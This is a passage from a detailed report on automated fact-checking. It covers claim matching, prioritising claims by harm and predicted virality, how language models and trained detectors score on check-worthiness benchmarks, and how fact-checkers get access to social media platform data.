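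A cut-off that is too strict splits one claim into several groups. If the software splits 60 posts repeating the minister's figure into three groups of 20, each group looks a third as popular as the claim really is, which affects the ranking. A cut-off that is too loose merges different claims. "Half of all homes sold" is close in meaning to "half of all homes bought with a mortgage", which is close to "half of all new mortgages", so the software may group all three together.

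The mortgage version is particularly hard to match correctly because its wording is nearly the same as the minister's, but the team found in its published check that the mortgage version is true and the minister's is false. The two embeddings will probably be very similar, so embeddings are best for finding candidates, and a more exact method should decide which ones match. With 1,100 groups and 5,000 checks in the archive, there are 5.5 million possible pairs. Keeping only the five nearest checks for each group leaves 5,500 pairs, few enough for a language model to examine one by one.

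Full Fact used to combine embeddings with a test of whether two sentences mentioned the same people, organisations and numbers, and has since added generative AI. The software also has to recognise different ways of writing the same amount. Full Fact's *How AI helps us detect 100,000 potential claims a day* gives the example of "$1B" and "$1 billion". Keyword search is still a useful addition, especially for rare names, and Lindén and colleagues found that Full Fact was using a keyword-ranking formula from the 1980s.

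The prompt should ask the language model whether the published check would settle the new claim, since similar claims can have different answers. The model also has to compare dates because, as Nakov and colleagues point out, a claim about infection rates may be wrong today and correct next week. If the minister says "last year" in January, the archived check may cover the wrong year. Finally, the model has to detect posts that quote the minister in order to disagree, so that a team seeking corrections doesn't contact someone who already has it right.

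When a claim has no match, the team can conclude little about whether it is true, because the archive covers only a small and selective part of what people say.

### Ranking by reach and harm

The 1,088 unmatched groups are far too many for a small team, so the software has to rank them. Popularity is the easiest factor to measure, but it is a poor guide by itself because, as Nakov and colleagues note, breaking news is often both popular and accurate. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) compares the task to ranking search results, where several factors determine what is relevant and people reasonably differ about them. This is a reason to let each team adjust how much weight the software gives to reach, harm, topic and speaker.

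Language models can estimate some of these factors from the text. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees had a model score each post's sense of urgency from 0 to 100. Earlier methods estimated this by counting things like exclamation marks and capital letters.

A monitoring system could also estimate whether people are likely to believe a claim. *Fact checking what matters* bases its model of harm on whether enough people believe a claim and could act on it. When there is no direct evidence of belief, it directs fact-checkers to consider how plausible the claim is, how easy it is to take in, whether it repeats a familiar story, how strongly it affects people's emotions and how credible its source seems. A language model could score all five as soon as a post appears. Its scores would probably be more consistent than people's, but they could be consistently wrong.

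Claims that could do serious damage if even one person believes them should go into a separate queue, however few people have seen them. Multiplying expected readers by harm per reader can rank these claims too low. Suppose a misleading statistic will reach 100,000 people and has a harm score of 1, while a rumour that a child abductor lives at a certain address will reach 500 people and has a score of 100. The statistic gets 100,000 points and the rumour 50,000, even though one reader who believes the rumour could attack whoever lives there.

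### Present virality or predicted spread?

A system can estimate how widely a claim has already spread or predict how widely it will spread. Ranking by current virality is simple and easy to explain, but a post reaches the top only after many people have seen it, and fact-checkers want earlier warning. One told Hrckova and colleagues that the team needed a tool to "alert us when something starts to spread before it becomes viral". Nakov and colleagues cite research finding that more than half of the spread of some viral claims came within ten minutes of posting.

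Ranking posts by present virality and ranking them by predicted spread can put them in opposite orders. For example, one post might have 10,000 shares but have slowed down and get only 300 more, while another has 150 shares and will get 6,000 more. Ranking by present virality puts the first post on top, although a fact-check of the second, published now, could reach far more people before they see the post.

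A system can predict a post's spread using only what exists when the post appears, such as its text, topic and author. Hrckova and colleagues recommend this for ranking articles and posts because it doesn't require waiting for readers' reactions. *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026) trained a model on monkeypox tweets with known engagement and used it to rank other tweets without those figures. The scores only rank the tweets, so a tweet with twice the score will not necessarily get twice the shares. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) compared posts with topics that were already trending. Its model had the most trouble recognising viral posts that spread through a community's own humour, personal relatability or outrage. Outrage is common in false stories, so this is a serious weakness for monitoring. The model was also not designed to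 predict the spread of posts written after its training period.

Waiting a few minutes provides better evidence. Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, tried to predict how many more retweets a tweet would get after its first 30 minutes. They used 1,774 cascades, each consisting of a tweet and its recorded retweets, about 295 claims. Their simplest model knew only how many tweets and retweets the cascade had at 30 minutes. They then added two measures of its shape, one for how the retweets were spread over time and one for how they were spread over generations. The second is

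H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the cascade at generation k, with the original tweet as generation 0. Suppose two cascades each have 16 members. In one, 15 people retweeted the original directly, which gives H ≈ 0.34. In the other, five people retweeted the original, five retweeted those, and five more retweeted them, which gives H ≈ 1.82. The two cascades are the same size, but the second is passing from person to person and may be more likely to keep growing.

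The shape helped a little overall, raising the share of variation in later growth that the model explained, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 31% to 32%. Among the 97 test cascades that were already busy at 30 minutes, the share rose from 25% to 40%. The estimated reductions in error were 2% and 12%, but both uncertainty ranges included zero, so the improvement could be due to chance. Because even the best result leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, a team could use a forecast like this to move a claim up a queue but should not use it to rule claims out. Half an hour is also too long to wait for claims that spread mostly within ten minutes.

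Early signals may be less useful for false stories than for true ones. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025) used the first tweets about a news story to predict whether it would be among the most widely shared 5%. The model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen viral story above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The score rose from 69% after one tweet to 91% after ten for true stories, but fell from 66% to 54% for false ones. Extra information should not normally make predictions worse, so the results for false stories are probably unstable. Still, they give no reason to be confident in predictions about the stories that matter most to fact-checkers.

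If the team has already published a check of a claim, claim matching can give an earlier warning than any of these forecasts, because the software can raise an alert the first time the claim is repeated, before the post has any shares. False claims often move from one European country to another, so software that matched claims across languages could raise an alert as soon as a claim reached the second country.

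For new claims, a sensible design would rank posts as they appear by likely harm and the author's record, then update the ranking every few minutes as shares come in. The team would get some false alarms about posts that never spread. The number it can tolerate depends on how long each one takes to dismiss.

### Alerting a person

The last program delivers the results. The 12 matches are worth sending immediately, because the team already has an article to share and may be able to get a correction while the debate is still in the news. A list each morning is enough for most new claims. Fact-checkers also need to run their own searches. Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* gives the example of finding all claims by Labour politicians that contain a quantity.

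Each alert should contain the claim, the speaker, the reason for its rank, any matching check and a link to the original clip. In the example, a fact-checker plays the minister's answer and confirms the match in under a minute. She rejects another of the 12 because it is the true statement about mortgages. At two minutes an item, reviewing all 42 takes 84 minutes. If the team lowered the threshold to show 200 items, reviewing them would take almost seven hours, and people would soon start to skip them.

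The fact-checker's decisions can also improve the system, since each rejected match is a new labelled example. But she only judges the items that reach her, so the system learns about its false alarms but not about the claims it missed. These misses add up across the steps: if each of the five steps before the alert keeps 95% of the claims that deserve a check, only 77% of them reach her (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

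To find out what the software misses, someone has to read sentences it discards. The detection step in the example discarded 13,200 sentences. A fact-checker could read a random 200 of them in about twenty minutes. If two deserved a check, that would suggest about 130 of the 13,200 do, though an estimate based on two sentences is very rough.

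## Can software reliably pick out the claims worth checking?

Software is good at recognising factual statements and at finding an existing fact-check that matches a new post. It is less reliable at deciding which statements deserve a check, partly because people disagree about that. Few sentences in a day's media deserve one, so even an accurate detector can overwhelm a small team with false alarms.

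### How researchers score a detector

To test a detector, researchers have people label a set of sentences, then compare the software's choices with the labels. Suppose a debate has 1,000 sentences, people label 50 of them as worth checking, and the software flags 80, including 40 of the 50. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that deserved flagging, is 40 ÷ 80 = 50%. Its recall, the share of deserving sentences that it flagged, is 40 ÷ 50 = 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

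F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 62%. A detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 5%, so its F1 would be under 10%.

Some studies instead report accuracy, the share of all sentences that the software labelled correctly. The detector in the example makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 sentences, so its accuracy is 95%. But a program that flagged nothing would also make 50 mistakes and score 95%.

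### ClaimBuster and the CheckThat! competitions

ClaimBuster, presented in 2017, was the first system to cover the whole process from detecting claims to checking them, according to Zeng and colleagues. Its detector used the words in a sentence, their parts of speech and the kinds of names in the sentence. The ClaimBuster dataset, which researchers still use for tests, has 23,533 labelled sentences from American presidential debates between 1960 and 2016.

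CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software, began in 2018. In 2019 teams had to rank the sentences of political debates and speeches by how much they deserved a check. According to *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat!* (2021), the organisers treated the choices of one American organisation, FactCheck.org, as the right answers. *HYBRINFOX at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that the best F1 scores in 2024 were 80% in English, 73% in Dutch and 57% in Arabic. The organisers' simple baseline scored 31%, 44% and 42%.

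The 2026 competition produced no new scores for choosing claims, because its three tasks are to find the scientific study behind a post, to check claims about numbers and dates, and to write the fact-checking article. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that experts have repeatedly called choosing claims particularly important to them.

Dierickx and colleagues also reviewed research on automated fact-checking for their 2022 report and found 21 papers with F1 scores, which ranged from 12% to 95.5%. The review covered every stage of fact-checking, so the range mixes different tasks and datasets and doesn't show how well software finds claims. They warn that the datasets were mostly in English and that non-experts had labelled some of them.

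### The best recent results

The highest recent scores come from small language models trained on labelled examples. In *MultiCW*, Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) compiled 123,722 examples in 16 languages, half of them worth checking. The best model they trained, mDeBERTa, labelled 92% of the test examples correctly, with 97% correct for formal writing and 87.5% for informal writing. They also tested 15 general-purpose language models, which got instructions but no further training. The best of these, Nemotron-4 340B, scored 79%, while GPT-4.1 scored 73% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72%.

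The trained models' scores are probably too high because of how Hyben and colleagues built the dataset. The formal examples worth checking came from fact-checkers' articles, while those not worth checking came from Wikipedia, so a model could do very well by learning to recognise the style of an encyclopedia. For 11 of the 16 languages, the researchers' sources had no informal examples that were not worth checking, so they translated English ones by machine. A model could then learn to recognise translated text. The trained models scored 96–98% in Portuguese, French and German, which are among those 11 languages, but 80–81% in Arabic, which had thousands of original examples of both kinds. This gap does not prove that the models relied on such cues, since Arabic may also be harder for them. But the general-purpose models had no chance to learn these cues, which may explain much of their apparent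 disadvantage.

Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, got the opposite result with newer general-purpose models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 2,740 sentences from the 2016 presidential debates and 317 English sentences from CheckThat! 2024. They gave each model the criteria and six examples. On the debates, the F1 score for sentences worth checking was 69% for GPT-5.2 and 63% for Claude. On CheckThat!, it was 73% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for Claude. Two of the researchers work at Factiverse, which sells fact-checking software, and the trained model it uses for customers scored only 51% on the debates and 55% on CheckThat!. Newer versions have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and may do better.

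The models made different kinds of mistakes on the debates, which can be worked out from the published scores. Claude flagged about 400 sentences and was right about nearly 90% of them, but it missed about half of the 725 sentences that people had labelled worth checking. GPT-5.2 found about 62% of those 725 sentences, and about 77% of its flags were right. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, found 90% of them, but it flagged two-thirds of all the sentences, so only 36% of its flags were right.

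Amatya and colleagues found a cheap way to correct such tendencies. For each new sentence, their program finds the *k* most similar sentences in a collection that people have labelled 1 (worth checking) or 0 (not worth checking). It then adjusts the model's score by the average mistake the model made on them:

corrected score = model's score + average of (label − model's score) over the *k* similar sentences

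Suppose the model scores a sentence 0.8, and it scored three similar sentences 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, which people had labelled 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting each score from its label gives −0.7, −0.9 and +0.4, which average −0.4. Adding this average to 0.8 gives a corrected score of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, so the program does not flag the sentence. This correction raised Claude's F1 from 63% to about 72% on the debates and from 76% to about 84% on the CheckThat! sentences.

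Recognising that a sentence makes a factual claim is easier than judging whether the claim is important enough to check. *AFaCTA* (2024) tested models only on the first task. GPT-4, a model from 2023, already did better than human experts on the sentences where it gave the same answer every time.

### Why it is harder to judge what deserves a check

Whether a sentence is factual depends mostly on the sentence itself, but whether it deserves a check also depends on who said it, who is listening and what else is going on. Hyben and colleagues' guidelines give "The shop on 5th Street closes at 9 PM" as an example of a claim with too little impact to check. But an almost identical claim, that the polling station on 5th Street closes at 9 PM, may cause people to lose their vote if somebody posts it on election day and the station really closes at 8. The same claim will matter very little the next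 day.

People who label the same sentences often disagree. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would come about by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors each mark half of 100 sentences as worth checking and agree on 79. If they had marked sentences at random, they would have agreed on about 50, so κ = (0.79 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.58. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random marking gives about 0.

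In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) measured how well three linguists agreed when labelling sentences from the Israeli parliament. The linguists' average κ was 0.58, and all three agreed on only 57% of the sentences. The test left out the hardest cases, because it used only the 65 of 100 sentences in which the linguists had already agreed on what the claims were.

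In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had three experts label 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum as worth checking, factual but unimportant, or not factual. All three experts agreed on 52% of the claims, and they scored 0.54 on a similar measure of agreement. Merging the two categories of claims not worth checking raised that score only to 0.57, so most of the disagreement was about whether a claim was worth checking, not why it wasn't.

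None of these people seem to have been professional fact-checkers, who might agree more often. However, *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* (2020) cites research showing very little overlap between the claims that different fact-checking organisations choose. This is partly deliberate, since a team may skip a claim that a competitor has already checked. But *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) compared the selection criteria on organisations' websites and found that these differ too. For example, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Full Fact also considers whether Facebook or Instagram users have flagged a post that qualifies for Meta's fact-checking programme, which software cannot detect from the post's text alone.

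As a result, datasets of American presidential debates differ widely in the share of sentences labelled worth checking. The share is 26% in the ClaimBuster data for 2016, but only 1% (46 of 4,584 sentences) in the debates that CheckThat! used as its test in 2019, where the labels follow FactCheck.org's choices. A detector that did perfectly by ClaimBuster's standard would score badly by the CheckThat! standard, because 25 of every 26 sentences it flagged would count as wrong.

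Some labels are also hard to defend. *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* examined sentences that a detector had ranked near the top but that were labeled not worth checking. One was Donald Trump's statement in 2018 that unemployment claims had hit a 45-year low, which many fact-checkers would probably be willing to check. The researchers strongly disagreed with several of the labels and found that similar statements had been labeled differently. A detector can therefore be marked wrong for flagging a claim that an editor might want checked.

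Better labels cannot remove two further difficulties. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* points out that to reject claims that are obviously true, people have to guess whether a claim is true before anyone has checked it. They also have to guess how much harm it will do, which can change even when the wording doesn't. The team that passed over an article on ivermectin for months, until people rushed to buy the drug, was judging the same text each time. A label from the early months would have been "not worth checking", and a detector trained on it would have learned a judgement that was wrong, or at least soon out of date.

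Researchers have tried to make the judgement more consistent by dividing it into parts. In *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (2020), the people who labelled Arabic tweets answered several questions instead of one. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) asked people to rate 160 claims separately for priority, public interest, likely harm to particular groups and apparent falsehood. This makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh public interest against harm.

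Disagreement between organisations is less of a problem for a single newsroom than for researchers, because a newsroom only needs software that agrees with its own editors. It can improve that agreement by giving the software the editors' past decisions, as in the method of Amatya and colleagues. Their program can also take in new decisions without retraining the model, which helps when an organisation's priorities change. But the software also picks up the team's biases and, Warren and colleagues warn, may magnify them.

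### What happens when few sentences deserve a check

The test sets contain a far higher share of sentences worth checking than a normal day's media. Suppose a detector scans 100,000 sentences a day, of which 500 deserve a check. With 90% recall, it flags 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,500, it produces 4,975 false alarms, and only 8% of its 5,425 alerts are right. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, there are about 500 false alarms and 47% of the alerts are right.

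In general, if *b* is the share of sentences that deserve a check and *f* is the share of the others that the software wrongly flags, then

precision = (recall × *b*) ÷ (recall × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is as small as 0.5%, *f* matters much more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add 50 good alerts a day, while lowering *f* from 5% to 4.5% would remove about 500 bad ones.

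The table adds two real models to the invented detectors, using the error rates implied by their scores on the 2016 debates. It assumes a person needs half a minute to read an alert and decide whether to keep it.

| Detector | Recall | Others wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Alerts that are right | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, loose | 90% | 5% | 5,425 | 8% | 45 hours |
| Invented, strict | 90% | 0.5% | 948 | 47% | 8 hours |
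| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 6.8% | about 7,100 | 4% | 59 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 2.1% | about 2,300 | 10% | 19 hours |

Almost 90% of Claude's flags were right in the debates, but only about 10% would be right in this stream, even though the model would make mistakes at the same rate. The figures for the two real models are probably too pessimistic, because much of a day's media consists of greetings, sports results and advertisements, which a model can rule out more easily than a politician's remarks in a debate. However, the people who labelled the debates took a broad view of what deserves a check, and a team that wants only one sentence in 200 would reject many of the sentences they accepted.

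Reading 5,425 alerts would take each member of a five-person team nine hours, leaving no time to check anything. Reading 948 would take each person about an hour and a half. That may still be too much, but it would replace reading 100,000 sentences, which no team of five could do.

Having a stronger model reread the loose detector's alerts could bring the results closer to the strict detector's. If it keeps 95% of the correct alerts and discards 90% of the false ones, 925 alerts remain, and 46% of them are correct. The stronger model would process only 5,425 sentences a day instead of 100,000. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. If both flag the same confident-sounding trivia, the second reading will remove far fewer false alerts.

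Even 450 good alerts are far more than five people can check in a day. If the team can check five claims a day, high recall is of little use to them, and they should raise the detector's threshold. A detector that finds 30% of the deserving sentences and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others would produce 200 alerts, three-quarters of them right, and each person could read a fifth of them in 20 minutes. It would miss 350 deserving sentences, and these may not be the least important ones. A detector's score shows how closely a sentence resembles those that people labelled worth checking, so a harmful rumour in clumsy language may score lower than a routine statistic.

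### Languages other than English

Detectors usually do worse outside English, though how much worse varies with the language and the data. In CheckThat! 2024, most Arabic entries had F1 scores between 50% and 55%, and the best was 23 points below the best English entry. In Dutch the gap was seven points. *IAI Group at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, trained on a mix of Spanish, Arabic and Dutch examples, later scored 78% on the Dutch test, five points more than the winner. GPT-4 scored 72% without such training.

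Older general-purpose models did poorly on Hebrew. Goldin and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 56 sentences that each contained one claim. With only a short instruction, the models matched the linguists' majority label for 30% and 38% of the sentences. With definitions and a few examples, this rose to 61% and 59%. Writing the instructions in Hebrew made little difference. A small Hebrew model trained on parliamentary proceedings and almost 5,000 labelled sentences scored 77% on a larger test. Its agreement with the person who labelled that test was κ = 0.63, slightly higher than the linguists' agreement with each other. On this evidence, the trained model predicted what a linguist would consider worth checking about as well as another linguist would.

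Models can apply some of what they learn to languages they were not trained on. When Hyben and colleagues tested their models on four further languages, including Italian and Dutch, accuracy was 87% for mDeBERTa and 81% for another trained model, down from 92% for both in the original languages. These figures have the same problem as the main ones, because the researchers again filled gaps with Wikipedia and translations.

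The best evidence for languages with few digital texts comes from a later stage, in which a model decides whether a claim is true. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested models on African languages and found that most were right only about 33% of the time when given no examples, though Gemma 3 27B came close to 60%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gave two small models incomplete or misleading evidence for 190 claims in each of four languages. Their accuracy fell further in Greek and Romanian than in the languages with more resources, and translating the material into English recovered part of the loss. Neither study tested the largest models, and finding a claim takes less knowledge than checking it, so detection in these languages may well be more accurate than these figures. A newsroom working in one of these languages would need to test detection on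 its own material to be sure.

Detectors work best in English, so translating everything into English first could help, but translation errors can hide claims worth checking. Hyben and colleagues examined machine translations by hand and found problems in 17 of 150 informal texts in English, French and German, and in 32 of 150 in Czech, Slovak and Polish. Formal texts had fewer problems, nine and 13 respectively. One translation had somebody deleting the coronavirus instead of releasing it, which turned a conspiracy theory into nonsense that no detector would flag. Another translated the name of the band Judas Priest literally. Current language models probably make fewer such mistakes.

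Claim detection in dialects remains largely untested. Hyben and colleagues left dialects out, along with posts that switch languages mid-sentence, which are common in much of Africa and South Asia. Their models also tended to miss informal claims made indirectly or sarcastically, and dialect and slang presumably contain many of these.

### Speech, memes and video

Most published scores for debates don't cover the step of turning speech into text. The CheckThat! organisers, for example, gave teams transcripts already divided into sentences. A monitoring system has to transcribe recordings, and Chun and colleagues cite word error rates of about 3% to 18%. If errors fell at random, a 15-word sentence would contain no mistakes 63% of the time at the lower rate (0.97¹⁵) and only 5% of the time at the higher one (0.82¹⁵).

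Most of these mistakes are harmless, but the few words the claim depends on, such as the number, what it counts and the year, have to be right. If errors were random, the software would get all three right 91% of the time at the lower error rate and 55% at the higher one. But real errors are not random, and names and numbers are probably among the words it gets wrong most often.

There are fewer figures for memes and videos. *MultiCW* contains no images. *MultiCaption* (2026) covers claims about images in many languages, and training on several languages at once improved the F1 scores of models such as Gemma and Qwen by nearly 8%. Published tests of claim detection lag behind models that process a picture and its words together, so it is unknown how many misleading memes these models would find.

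### Finding claims that somebody has already checked

Software does much better at claim matching, because there is usually a right answer. In 2023, Pikuliak and colleagues published MultiClaim, a dataset that links 28,000 social media posts in 27 languages to the fact-checks that cover them. It contains about 206,000 claims from the work of 142 fact-checking organisations. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a competition that used an extended version of the dataset. Programs from 31 teams had to suggest ten published checks for each post, and a program succeeded on a post if a right one was among the ten.

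The winning program in 2025 succeeded for 96% of the posts when the post and the check were in the same language, and for 86% when they could be in different languages. The best model from 2023 scored 73% and 71% on the same tests. In 2023, translating everything into English first clearly gave better results, but by 2025 multilingual models did about as well on the original texts.

The winning program's score also depended on how many published checks it had to search.

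| Language | Published checks to search | Posts with a right check in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| English | 145,287 | 91.6% |
| Portuguese | 32,598 | 92.6% |
| Spanish | 25,440 | 97.4% |
| Arabic | 21,153 | 98.6% |
| Turkish | 12,536 | 94.8% |
| Polish | 8,796 | 92.6% |
| German | 7,485 | 95.8% |
| French | 6,316 | 97.2% |
| Malay | 686 | 100% |
| Thai | 583 | 99.5% |

The perfect score in Malay is based on 93 posts and a very small archive, so ten suggestions cover more than 1% of it. English has the lowest score, probably because its archive is by far the largest and contains many similar claims. Peng and colleagues conclude that languages without training examples are still a big challenge, because most programs did worse in Turkish and Polish, which the organisers had not announced in advance. But the winner's scores in these two languages were no lower than in English, so the problem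 may already be smaller than the other programs' results suggest.

The 86% result across languages also comes mostly from a few language pairs. Of the 5,322 links between posts and checks in that test, 2,337 connect a Hindi post with an English check. The Central European fact-checkers who look for earlier checks in Germany can learn little from this result, because the test has no Czech or Slovak posts and no Polish post that matches a German check.

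Peng and colleagues also report that about 15% of the links in the original dataset depend on an image or video, so a program that reads only text should miss them. The 96% score suggests that such links were rarer in the newer posts, or that a program could often guess the subject from the surrounding words. The dataset is also missing many correct links, so the test sometimes counts a correct suggestion as wrong.

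For monitoring, the test's biggest weakness is that every post in it has a matching check. Most claims in a day's media have none, and the competition did not measure how often a program would wrongly match them to one. In the earlier example of a debate and a day of posts, 12 of 1,100 groups of claims matched a published check. If the software wrongly matched 1% of the other 1,088, it would produce about 11 false matches, almost as many as the real ones.

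## Can a monitoring system reach the content it should watch?

Monitoring software can reach most broadcasts, newspapers and parliamentary debates, some public social media posts, and almost nothing in private chats. The programs that competed in CheckThat! worked on text the organisers had already collected, but a newsroom has to collect its own. On social media, it can collect only what each platform lets outsiders read.

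A monitoring system can easily reach the housing minister's radio interview, because anyone with a receiver can record it. Social media is harder to reach, and fact-checkers deal with a lot of false content there. In the February 2026 survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, 78.1% of organisations named Meta's platforms (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads) as a common source of false or misleading content. X followed at 59.9%, then TikTok at 59.1%, YouTube at 24.8% and Telegram at 13.9%. These shares depend partly on where fact-checkers can look, since a team with no good way to search Telegram will not find many falsehoods there.

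### Facebook and Instagram

Many fact-checkers watched Facebook and Instagram through CrowdTangle until Meta closed it in August 2024. Its developers designed it for marketing, according to Hrckova and colleagues, which probably explains its emphasis on virality. Meta now offers the Meta Content Library instead.

Meta states that the library includes posts on Facebook pages, groups and events, along with posts by public profiles that are verified or have at least 100 followers. Its coverage of Instagram and Threads is similar. The library is free, and users can search for words inside images, save lists of accounts and set up dashboards. A fact-checker with access can therefore do by hand much of what she used to do in CrowdTangle. However, she will not see a false story posted on an unverified profile with fewer than 100 followers until a larger account repeats it.

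Getting access is the first difficulty. Applicants must belong to a university or to a non-profit body whose main purpose or core activity is scientific or public interest research. According to Meta's *Get access*, an independent French centre takes two to three weeks to review an application, and Meta takes another two to three weeks to process it. A non-profit fact-checking organisation can reasonably argue that it does public interest research, but a commercial newspaper can't. Social Media Lab pointed out that CrowdTangle had been open to journalists, while its replacement shut out for-profit newsrooms.

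Fortune's *Meta pulled its disinformation tracker from Facebook* (2024) reported that organisations in Meta's fact-checking programme would also get access to the library, and Meta confirmed in a letter that it was adding them. About 49 of the 141 organisations in the 2026 survey were for-profit media companies. Any of them that gained access as Meta's partners would presumably lose it if Meta ended the partnership.

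The second difficulty is that programs can query the library only from inside one of two secure computing environments, so a team cannot send a constant stream of posts to the claim detector on its own computers. The programs use an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another, and a single query can return up to 100,000 results. Approved users can download posts only from widely known accounts, which on Facebook means pages with at least 15,000 followers and profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000. If 300 of the 800 pages on a team's list are that large, the team can export their posts and run its own detector on them, but a person has to read the other 500 pages in a browser.

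### The queue that Meta gives its partners

Organisations in Meta's fact-checking programme also get a queue of posts that users have reported or that Meta's software has flagged as possibly misleading. A partner organisation chooses a post, checks it and rates it, and Meta then labels it and shows it to fewer people. The queue is useful for monitoring because it draws on information that outsiders lack, such as how many users reported a post.

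Meta's queue also has gaps. Meta does not let partners rate politicians' own posts, so the queue is no help if the housing minister repeats the claim about first-time buyers on Facebook. It also favours posts that have already spread widely. Central European fact-checkers, and some in other countries where English is not the main language, complain that it works less well in smaller languages. This is probably because Meta's software has fewer examples to learn from in Slovak than in English, and fewer users report posts. Better multilingual models should have narrowed this gap since Hrckova and colleagues heard these complaints in 2021–22, but outsiders can't easily find out. Marcel Kiełtyka of the Polish organisation Demagog, asked about its work with Meta for XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*, cited a confidentiality agreement and declined to give details.

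Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States, and did so that spring, when the first Community Notes written by users began to appear. American partners lost the queue and their income from the programme. The programme has continued elsewhere. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted nearly 160 participating projects early that year, about a third of all active fact-checking projects. The International Fact-Checking Network found that the share of its signatories taking part fell from 61.4% in 2024 to 56.2% in 2025.

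Community Notes might tell fact-checkers which posts need attention, as the queue did, and some of the people Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed already followed notes on X for early leads. Meta's notes seem to be a poor source. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked since April 2025 by the American bureau of the news agency AFP carried a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X that the bureau had checked. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta told Indicator that it labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the American fact-checking programme, and that its notes system needs time to establish itself. Meta's figure and Indicator's could both be true, because volunteers may be writing notes on different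 subjects. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026), a review of the 2026 midterm elections, found that notes did reach politicians' posts but were not always fact-checks.

The queue may not last much longer outside the United States. On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries and said it hoped the notes would make the fact-checking programme unnecessary. It gave no date for the change and said fact-checking would continue as before during the test, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected the next day, arguing that notes often rely on the work of fact-checkers (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

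Contracts add to the uncertainty. Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reports that Meta renewed many contracts outside the United States only until the end of 2026, often for much less money. Its contract with the Australian news agency AAP also ends then, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). A team that starts each morning with the queue could lose its main source of leads and, on average, about a third of its income at the same time. Logically Facts, an Irish organisation, stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its revenue from Meta and TikTok, according to Ryan.

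### X, TikTok, YouTube and Telegram

On X, the main obstacle is cost. Fact-checkers used to monitor it for free with TweetDeck, a dashboard that showed many searches and lists side by side. In July 2023 the company limited TweetDeck, now X Pro, to paying users. Earlier that year it had ended free access to its API for researchers. A subscription to read 10,000 posts a month through the API cost $100, and one for a million posts cost $5,000.

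Suppose a team follows 800 accounts that together publish 4,000 posts a day, or 120,000 a month. Under the 2023 prices it would have needed the larger subscription, at $60,000 a year. In the 2026 survey, 37% of organisations had budgets of $100,000 or less, so the subscription would have taken more than half of their money. In early 2026 X began charging about half a cent for each post read, so the same accounts would cost about $600 a month, which a small team might afford. Reading a whole country's five million posts a day would still cost $25,000 a day, far more than any fact-checking organisation could afford.

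TikTok is stricter about who can apply. Since 2023 it has offered a research API to approved researchers at non-profit institutions in the United States and Europe, so an Argentine or Kenyan fact-checking team cannot use it. New videos can take up to two days to appear, so the API is useful for studying how past claims spread but too slow for catching new ones. TikTok also runs its own fact-checking programme, in which 14.6% of the organisations surveyed in 2026 took part. Everyone else has to monitor the app by hand or pay a commercial monitoring company.

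YouTube gives anyone free access to its API, with a standard daily allowance of about 100 searches, each returning up to 50 videos. This is enough to follow a list of channels, because looking up a known channel's new videos uses much less of the allowance than a search. But the results contain titles and descriptions, while the claim is usually in the speech. Only a video's owner can download its captions through the API, and YouTube forbids downloading videos without permission, so a system can find a video and still have no authorised way to get the words spoken in it.

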